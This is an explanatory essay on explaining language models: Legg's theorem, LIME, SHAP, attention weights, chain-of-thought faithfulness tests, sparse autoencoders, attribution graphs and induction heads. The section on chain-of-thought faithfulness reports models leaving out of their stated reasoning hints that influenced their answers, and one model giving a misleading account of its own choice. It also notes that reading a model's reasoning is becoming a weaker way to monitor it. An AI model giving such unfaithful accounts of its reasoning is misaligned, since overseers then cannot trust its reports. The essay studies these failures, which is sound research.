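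No one has written such a program, and a learning algorithm might never find it. For example, many neural networks are exactly equivalent to a decision tree, but the tree may be astronomically large, and an algorithm that searches for trees directly could run for longer than the age of the universe without finding it. The imaginary program shows that broad knowledge could, in principle, come in readable pieces, but it doesn't refute 1a3orn's prediction, which is about models that learn.

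### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

Cole Wyeth (2025) makes a more mathematical argument in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, though he describes it as intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would change as it learned until it looked like noise. Transformers already resemble this in one respect, since a fairly simple training algorithm produces an extremely complicated model.

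Part of his support comes from a theorem that Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* The theorem concerns infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some computer program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

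The theorem states that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then

K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

The proof uses the fact that, for any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its guess. For example, a predictor might guess 0 at the start and afterwards guess that the last bit will repeat. The program outputs 1 first, so the predictor guesses 1 next and the program outputs 0. This pattern continues, producing the very simple sequence 101010..., and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

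A program can generate the opposing sequence using only the predictor's code and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. The predictor can't learn this sequence, so if it can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the opposing sequence must have a complexity greater than n. The predictor must then have a complexity of about n or more.

### What the theorem implies about readability

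The theorem applies to every transparent learner, including programs made of rules or counts, just as it does to neural networks. But it only limits how short the program can be, and a long program can be easier to read than a short one.

One of Legg's own predictors is as complex as his theorem requires but still decomposable. He describes it to show that his minimum is nearly exact: it is only slightly longer than n bits and learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and waits until h of them have produced enough output. It then picks one whose output matches the sequence so far and copies its next bit. These instructions fit in a paragraph. Nearly all the predictor's length comes from the single number h, which is how many of those programs generate infinite sequences. The meaning of h is easy to state, even though working out its value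 may be hopeless.

Even a short program can be very hard to understand. One program that fits on a single line takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats this with the result. Mathematicians haven't been able to prove that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

The theorem also concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, which is more than predicting language requires. Some simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s. Legg also proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. Only sequences that are "practically impossible to compute" require a long predictor. People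 don't perform such computations when they write, so the theorem doesn't show that a program must be complicated to learn to predict human text.

That short predictor would be too slow to use. After 100 bits, it would have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or more than 10^60 steps in total. A language model has to answer in seconds, so it needs to store what it has learned instead of searching for it again each time. Wyeth makes the related point that once people are using the trained model, it does the learning rather than the simple training algorithm. A fast and knowledgeable predictor will probably have to be large, but this conclusion depends on practical limits of time and data that Legg's main theorem leaves out.

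Wyeth also argues from compression. A file that is as short as possible looks like noise, because someone could use any remaining pattern to shorten it further. If understanding something means compressing it, a system with deep knowledge should look like noise from the outside. But a learner doesn't have to compress its knowledge that far. A dictionary's headings, alphabetical order and standard entry layout take up space, but they let readers look up words, which nobody could do in a much smaller compressed copy. A developer with storage to spare could likewise keep a learner's knowledge in a readable format.

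### What a readable alternative could be

In August 2025, participants in a forum discussion tried to work out what alternative Yudkowsky could have had in mind. A comment on Wyeth's post illustrates the difficulty with the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers write this fact and everything else the system needs to know into the source code, the code will become extremely complicated. If a learning algorithm discovers the fact instead, that algorithm may be short and clear, but the algorithm that produced GPT-3 was also short and clear.

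Yudkowsky may have objected to matrices in particular, or to the number of weights. GPT-3's 175 billion weights would be no easier for a person to understand as the strengths of 175 billion arrows in an unlabelled causal diagram. A model with only 175,000 weights might be easier to study, but if it knew the roughly 20,000 words an average adult knows, it would have fewer than nine weights for each word and everything it knows about that word. Yudkowsky may also have thought that the problem was unavoidable and that people should stop building such systems. The discussion also produced some more promising suggestions.

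One approach is to restrict how developers build a system so that they can prove things about it. It is easy to write a program that is certain to stop, for example by giving every loop a fixed number of repetitions, but it may be impossible to tell whether a program found on the internet will stop. Legg shows that this approach has limits. For any consistent formal system that can express claims about what predictors learn, there is a level of complexity beyond which it can't prove that any predictor learns every sequence up to that level. He estimates this level at only about 1,000 bits.

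His result doesn't rule out proofs of narrower properties, for example, that a program stops or never deletes a file. Such a proof could make a system safer without making its outputs easier to explain.

Another suggestion is a learner that stores its concepts in a known format and uses them in a known way, even if there are a billion of them. Nobody could read them all, but a person could look up the few behind a particular output, as in the classifier with 50,000 weights, and software could search the rest. An n-gram model already works like this, with token sequences in place of concepts. This partly answers the complaint about size but doesn't solve Wentworth's problem, since someone would still have to find out what each learned concept refers to.

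Some participants thought Yudkowsky wanted to separate a system's knowledge from the rules it uses to form beliefs and make decisions. The knowledge could be vast and unreadable as long as people understood the rules and the goal. A transformer has no such division, because the same weights contribute to both. Even in a system with that division, a goal such as keeping people healthy would have to refer to the system's own concepts of people and health, which would be in the unreadable part. Someone who could read the goal still wouldn't know what the system was trying to achieve.

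## Explaining a transformer by its inputs and its stated reasoning

If any model that knows a lot about the world will be hard to understand, developers can accept that and explain its outputs afterwards. The best argument for this is that people already use transformers for work such as translation and open conversation, where nobody has a transparent learner of similar quality. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) adds that a method which treats the model as a black box will also work on future models. The explanations can be short lists of words, or sentences that the model writes and a user can ask about.

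### Deleting words and calculating gradients

The simplest way to find out which words mattered is to delete one, run the model again and see how the output changes. Suppose a transformer estimates the probability that a comment is favourable. The numbers below are invented.

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 |
| funny | 0.8 |
| not funny | 0.1 |

Deleting "not" from "not funny" raises the probability by 0.7, and deleting "funny" raises it by 0.3, so the two words get scores of −0.7 and −0.3. Each score correctly measures the effect of deleting its word from the comment, but the scores add up to −1.0, while the probability for the whole comment is only 0.4 lower than for the empty text.

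Deletion can also miss words that matter. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb", deleting either word may not change the model's prediction because the other is enough to produce it. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a method that removes one word at a time did badly at explaining decision trees, whose output often stays the same after a single change.

Gradient attribution calculates how fast the output would change if the numbers in a token's vector changed slightly. A single backward calculation gives these rates for every token, whereas deleting each word of a 1,000-word text in turn takes 1,000 runs. But a gradient only describes tiny changes. If the model is almost certain, these hardly affect the output, so even a decisive word can get a low score. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* describes a common variant called integrated gradients, which measures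 importance relative to a baseline input, such as a blank text. It adds up the gradients along a path from the baseline to the real text.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a general reason to doubt both approaches. It requires a faithful attribution to predict what happens when the input changes, and requires the changed inputs to resemble the model's training data. Gradients fail the first condition because changing a vector slightly is different from removing a word, and deletion fails the second because few training texts have words missing.

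### LIME

LIME summarises the effects of many deletions at once. Ribeiro and colleagues describe these steps for a text:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with some words deleted at random. Their tests used 15,000.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Copies with few deletions count the most.
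4. Choose a small number of words, ten in the tests, that best account for the probabilities, and fit a linear model to them.

The weights of this small linear model are the explanation, and they can reveal serious faults. One non-transformer classifier was 94% accurate at telling newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects.

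Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME was faithful by using it on models whose reasons they already knew. They trained logistic regression and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, and limited each model to ten words per review. LIME found more than 90% of the words the models had used. This is a good result, but these models were transparent and could be explained without LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even among texts close to the original, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Rudin's objection that a simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere can therefore apply even to a single output.

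Take "not funny" as an example. If LIME weighted the four texts in the table equally, the best linear model would start at 0.65, subtract 0.4 for "not" and add nothing for "funny". It would therefore give "not funny" a probability of 0.25, while the transformer gave it 0.1.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out to remove such discrepancies. They require the scores to add up to the model's output, starting from a base value. A missing input must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes more, its score must not fall. They prove that only one set of scores meets these conditions, the Shapley values that game theorists use to divide a payment among players who earned it together. Their method, SHAP, estimates these values. The score for word i is

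φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where n is the number of words, S runs over every set of words that leaves out i, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the output when only those words are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. The score is therefore the average effect of adding the word, over every order in which someone could add the words.

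With two words, each fraction is ½:

- φ(not) = ½(0.4 − 0.5) + ½(0.1 − 0.8) = −0.4
- φ(funny) = ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(0.1 − 0.4) = 0

The scores now add up to −0.4, the difference between "not funny" and the empty text. The score for "funny" is zero because its effects cancel out: the word raises the probability by 0.3 on its own and lowers it by 0.3 after "not". A model that ignored "funny" and subtracted 0.4 whenever "not" appeared would get the same two scores, so the zero doesn't show that a model ignored the word.

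SHAP on real text is also an approximation. Two words have four combinations, but 200 words have more than 10^60, so the software has to sample them. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* notes that the computation required limits SHAP's use on long texts. The software also needs something to put in place of each missing word. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over the words that could plausibly be there, but many versions simplify this by assuming that the inputs are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

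### Tests on language models

Nobody has a list of the words a large transformer used, so researchers test attributions by deleting words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines two common measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls after removing the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency is how far it falls after removing all the others. If a probability of 0.9 drops to 0.3 without the top ten words, but only to 0.85 when those ten are the only words left, the explanation does well on both measures.

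*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) used tests of this kind to compare LIME, deletion and gradient methods on six language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deleted whole sentences from prompts, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the probability of the original response fell. Its graph-based method beat the alternatives in all 40 comparisons on two models with 8 billion weights each. Such results can show that one attribution method is better than another, but not how much of the model's calculation the best one captures. The tests also share the weakness of deletion, since the model may respond strangely to text with gaps.

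A more direct test is to change something inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 internal features instead of words. These features are directions in a model's activity that seem to stand for concepts. The SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with how strongly each feature affected the output when researchers altered it, but no reliable relation to whether the effect was positive or negative. The weights of a simple linear classifier trained on the features predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.41. A SHAP score may therefore identify an important feature but get the sign of its effect wrong.

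### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer an explanation without extra calculation, because the model already computes them. They set how much information each position takes from the others, and software can display them as highlighting over the text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights work as explanations in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and was often combined with a single layer of attention.

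They first compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradients and by deletion. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. A correlation of 0.37 means two rankings put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1.

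Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would leave the output unchanged. In one negative review, the model gave the most weight to "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for its output. But they found other weights that highlighted unrelated words such as "was" and gave the same output of 0.01. They concluded that people should not treat attention as an explanation.

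Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations Jain and Wallace had found but objected to their second experiment. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time, separately from the network that computes them, and had not shown that a trained model would ever produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention could still be one valid explanation among several.

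Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention at all. On a news task, forcing equal attention to every word lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could hardly explain the model's results there. For tasks where attention seemed to matter more, they trained a simple network that processed each word without its context and used the LSTM's attention weights to weight the words. It scored 0.905 on film reviews, compared with 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently. The original weights clearly contained information about which words mattered in the reviews. On a medical task, however, the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

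Both papers studied LSTMs, so their numbers don't apply directly to transformers. The underlying difficulty is probably greater in a transformer, which computes attention in every layer. By the later layers, the vector at the position of "waste" also contains information from other words, so attention to that position is no longer attention to that word alone.

### When the methods disagree

Applying several of these methods to the same prediction often produces different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had seen the methods give different explanations. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

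Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, on an LSTM that classified news. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were in the same position in both rankings. This measure is strict, because a word ranked third by one method and fourth by the other counts as a disagreement. Gradient methods tended to agree better with one another, but two of them shared only 61% of their top words even when order was ignored. When the researchers asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the answers were either arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions that they didn't know.

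The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. In the "not funny" example, deletion gives "funny" a score of −0.3 and SHAP gives it zero, and both scores are computed correctly. But a person who wants to know whether "funny" counted against the comment needs to understand both formulas before either score is useful.

### Whether models mention what influenced them

Many people now ask the model itself to explain its answer. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before it answers. Anyone can read these steps, and they can express conditions and comparisons that a list of word scores can't.

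To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, so researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint, as a faithful account should.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when Anthropic ran such experiments in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that models in the same experiments revealed their use of hints in 1% to 20% of cases. In both summaries, most of the reasoning left out a hint that had influenced the model.

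Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced them, and this share depended more on a model's training than on its size. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), he separated the models' preliminary reasoning from their final answers in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The final answers omitted the hint in more than half of these cases. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

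These percentages depend on how mentions are identified. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, some pairs of classifiers gave the same answer barely more often than they would by chance.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In its tests, models wrote many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts gave a faithful account rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. For hints hidden in black squares or in metadata, extra attempts made little difference. The objection is a fair defence of some omissions, but a user normally sees only one chain of thought,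 and an incomplete one can still omit the reason that decided the answer.

Other tests alter the reasoning instead of the question. Young describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes making the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step, then checking whether the answer changes. It warns that training a model to do better on one such test may not improve its results on another.

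### Whether explanations help predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests with hints will become less informative, because better models fall for fewer hints. They propose that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test gives a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer. The predictor then guesses how the first model will answer a slightly different question, once without its explanation and once with it. The measure is

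gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with human users as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues call its results positive too.

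Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models were drawing on knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes still provided about nine-tenths of the gain, which fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, for example. The drop was consistent across all five families, which supports the view that models have some privileged knowledge of their own reasons. But most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of how any capable model might decide.

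Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it should avoid taking action when the number of deaths was equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The main test used tables of data about patients, employees and bank customers, which the researchers had turned into sentences with yes-or-no questions. Transparent learners often do well on such data anyway. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the measure to free-text answers is an open problem. They also don't know how well their results apply to models with a reason to hide something. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), monitoring GPT-6 Astra by reading its reasoning is less reliable than it was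 for the previous model.

### What a transparent model's weights would also give

Much of what attribution methods estimate for a transformer is available directly from a linear model. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the inputs are independent, the SHAP value of an input to a linear model is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

where wᵢ is its weight, xᵢ its value and E[xᵢ] its average value. In the four-word film classifier, "wonderful" had a weight of +2.1. If the word occurs once in every tenth review, its SHAP value is 2.1 × 0.9 = 1.89 in a review that contains it once, and 2.1 × (−0.1) = −0.21 in a review that doesn't. Deleting the word lowers the score by 2.1, and the gradient is also 2.1. The methods still give different numbers, but all of them come from one weight, and anyone can work out why they differ. Similarly, if the newsgroup classifier had been linear, its owner could have found the fault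 by looking up the weight on "Posting", without running the model on thousands of altered texts.

Only the post hoc methods can explain the transformers that people use for tasks a linear model can't do. Written explanations can also describe meanings that word weights can't express. The film classifier counted "wonderful only as a cure for insomnia" as praise. A transformer could classify the review as negative and explain that the compliment is sarcastic. The user could ask which phrase showed the sarcasm, but would still need a separate test to find out whether the sarcasm had affected the label.

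## Explaining a transformer by its internal features and circuits

One such test would be to find the activity inside the transformer that represents sarcasm, suppress it and see whether the label changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain transformers this way. They look for features, which are directions in a model's activity that seem to represent concepts, and circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation.

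### Why single neurons mix concepts

Neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward networks, are the obvious place to start because the rotation that scrambles a transformer's other numbers leaves them unchanged. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains that neurons in language models typically perform several unrelated functions, although some neurons in image networks appear to represent a single visual concept. The likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them.

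An invented example shows how two neurons can represent three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| sarcasm | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If a text is only about rain, the activity is (−0.5, −0.87). To find out which concept is present, one multiplies the activity by each row of the table, number by number, and adds the products in each row to get that concept's score. Rain scores about 1 and the others each score about −0.5, so ignoring negative scores leaves only rain. A sarcastic text about rain has the activity (−1, 0), and rain and sarcasm each score 0.5. If all three concepts are present, they cancel out and the activity is zero.

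The arrangement therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once. This condition usually holds for a language model, because most texts mention only a tiny fraction of the things people can write about. But someone who studied neuron 1 alone would find that it responds to Texas, sarcasm and rain, and could not say what it means.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the separate concepts. It takes a vector x of the model's activity and rewrites it as a few active features out of many. In its standard form, it calculates

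f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has many more entries than x, and each entry is the strength of one feature. The second line adds up the features' directions, in proportion to their strengths, to produce x̂, a reconstruction of the original activity. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

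The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using features. For example, if λ is 0.1, a feature with a strength of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.05. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. In the example above, an autoencoder with three features could describe the text about rain with only one of them.

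Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. They name each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, so Wentworth's warning that a label can give false confidence applies here too. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a mislabeled feature in *Circuit Tracing*, from their study of addition, where they could check a feature on every possible pair of numbers. They had thought the feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common with vaguer subjects, such as the many degrees of refusing a request.

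The features can also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model by Anthropic, completes with the word "during". No single feature was active for all twelve. Training a larger set of features captures more of the model's activity but seems to make each feature more specific.

### Building a replacement model

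A list of active features describes the model's state at one point without showing how one feature leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a related network called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the feed-forward networks themselves. At each layer ℓ, it reads the model's vector xˡ and calculates the features

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. It then predicts the output of that layer's feed-forward network by adding up contributions from the features in this layer and all earlier ones. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty of λ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ) for each feature i, where ‖W_dec,i‖ measures how strongly the feature writes to later layers. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty mainly depends on how many features are active, and making an active feature stronger costs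 little.

Replacing the feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a model made of features that keeps the original model's attention. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token.

To explain one output, the researchers adjust the replacement model to fit that text. They add error terms that make up the difference between its activity and the original model's, and they hold the attention weights at the values the original model computed. For that text, each feature's input (before the threshold) is then a simple sum. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

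A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the strength of s and w is the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin", it contributes 1.2. This is the same arithmetic as in the four-word film classifier, with learned features in place of words.

An attribution graph displays these contributions, with features as nodes and contributions as arrows. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the least important ones. Even then, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers therefore group similar features by hand to get a diagram people can follow.

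### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of Texas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin". The model might have taken two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

The attribution graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it makes the model more likely to name one. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group both activated a group labelled "say Austin", which raised the probability of that answer. The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

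The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activity in the original model. They fixed the groups and labels before measuring the results. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups and hardly affected "say a capital". The model then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

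They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a similar graph, in which features for California led to "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is much better evidence than a score for each word. LIME or SHAP could show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but neither could show the step through Texas, because "Texas" isn't in the prompt. At least for this prompt, the explanation also passes the test Gao and colleagues use for models that are interpretable by construction, since changing the part people can read changes the output in the expected way.

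Other researchers have traced similar prompts through models with public weights. *ADAG* (2026) describes software that groups and labels features automatically, and applies it to Llama 3.1 8B. Altering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" with a probability of 52.7% and gave "Oklahoma" 22.1%. Altering a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Many other groups hardly affected the answer. For example, "Austin" kept a probability of 96.5% after a change to the group for western state capitals. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a public set of about 2.5 million features for Google's Gemma-2-2B. To help interpret them, a language model writes four or five variations of a prompt, keeping its structure but changing the places or people. When a model's weights are public, people outside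 the company that made it can therefore check such explanations.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those show only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The replacement model also differs considerably from the original. Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for a small 18-layer transformer and tested the largest on ordinary text, using only tokens that the transformer predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two models agreed on the most likely token in 50% of cases. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this transformer and 21.7% for Haiku.

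The error terms make the outputs match exactly for a single prompt, but nobody can interpret these terms. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell what led to the refusal.

Making a graph short enough to read removes more information. For another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues removed different numbers of nodes and calculated a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the most important nodes comes from the remaining features.

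| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Rudin's objection to simplified explanations applies here too, but the researchers can measure part of what their explanation leaves out, which a user reading a persuasive written explanation cannot do.

Missing features also make it hard to draw conclusions from what a graph doesn't contain. When Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the second line began, which suggests the model had selected possible rhymes in advance. They found such features in only about half the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may have chosen the rhyme later, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

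Even a replacement model that accurately reproduces the original model's activity might do so by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes to both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. On a more favourable measure, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs are a good source of hypotheses about a model, but each hypothesis needs to be tested by experiment.

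Another large gap is that the method does not explain why attention moves information from one position to another. It holds the attention weights fixed, so it shows only what information moved. When Haiku was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, it chose option B, 1945. The graph showed only that features for the tokens after "(B)" led to the answer, not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

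### Induction heads

Researchers have explained one common use of attention. If a text says "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word is probably "Sally". Many transformers predict this with an induction head, a circuit that spans two attention layers. The first layer copies into each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before. At the second "Aunt", the later layer attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "Sally", as the prediction.

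An n-gram model does nearly the same thing, but it counts what followed the same tokens in a training collection instead of earlier in the text. A weakness of plain counting is that it gives all the probability to a single next word if the last two words have occurred together only once before. Designers of n-gram models dealt with this by smoothing, which takes some probability from the words already seen and gives it to others.

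D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that an induction circuit can do this too. In their construction, the first layer copies the k preceding tokens to each position. The second compares them with the last k tokens of the text and gives more weight to closer matches. The probability of token m is

P(m) = [e^κ/V + Σ e^β(M) N_M(m)] / [e^κ + Σ e^β(M) N_M]

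The sum runs over every set M of positions that could match, including the empty set. N_M is the number of earlier places that match in exactly those positions, and N_M(m) is the number of those places that are followed by m. β(M) is the sum of the weights for the matching positions, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and κ comes from a special token at the start of the text. Without that token, the e^κ terms disappear.

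Suppose a text ends with "red fox", and the weights are such that an earlier place in the text counts 9 times if it matches both words, 3 times if it matches one and once if it matches neither. "Red fox" occurred once before, followed by "ran". Two other places match one word, and both are followed by "slept". Three places match neither word, and two of these are followed by "ate" and one by "sat". The totals are 9 for "ran", 6 for "slept", 2 for "ate" and 1 for "sat", so the probabilities are 50%, 33%, 11% and 6%. A plain count of what followed "red fox" would give "ran" 100%.

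Very large weights make the circuit behave like a plain count, because exact matches then outweigh everything else. The starting token adds a small constant to every word's total. In the example, if e^κ is 2 and the vocabulary has ten words, each word gains 0.2. A word that hasn't occurred in any of these places then gets a probability of 1%. Both methods correspond to standard ways of smoothing n-gram models.

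D'Angelo and colleagues also trained transformers and found the attention patterns their theory predicted. The trained models matched or outperformed the standard counting methods in the settings where smoothing should help. A person could work through this algorithm by hand on a short text. Other researchers have reproduced the behaviour of induction heads in a model that isn't a neural network.

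The transformers in these experiments learned from artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the k tokens before it. In a large language model trained on ordinary text, many other circuits can influence the same prediction, so the formula would explain only part of the model's output. Still, the result shows that a transformer can learn a method that people had already invented and written down, which counts against the view that whatever a transformer learns must be unreadable.

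### Several explanations for one behaviour

Finding an algorithm that fits a model's behaviour doesn't prove that the model uses it. For example, a program can check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once by sorting the list and comparing it with that sequence, or by looking for duplicates. Both methods always give the same answer.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers that perform this check by six methods, four of which use sorting. They made 100 versions of each, all at least 96% accurate, and tested whether comparing the models' internal activity could show which ones used the same method. Higher scores on their measure mean the methods are harder to tell apart. The sorting methods scored 0.43 with one another on average and 0.01 with the other two.

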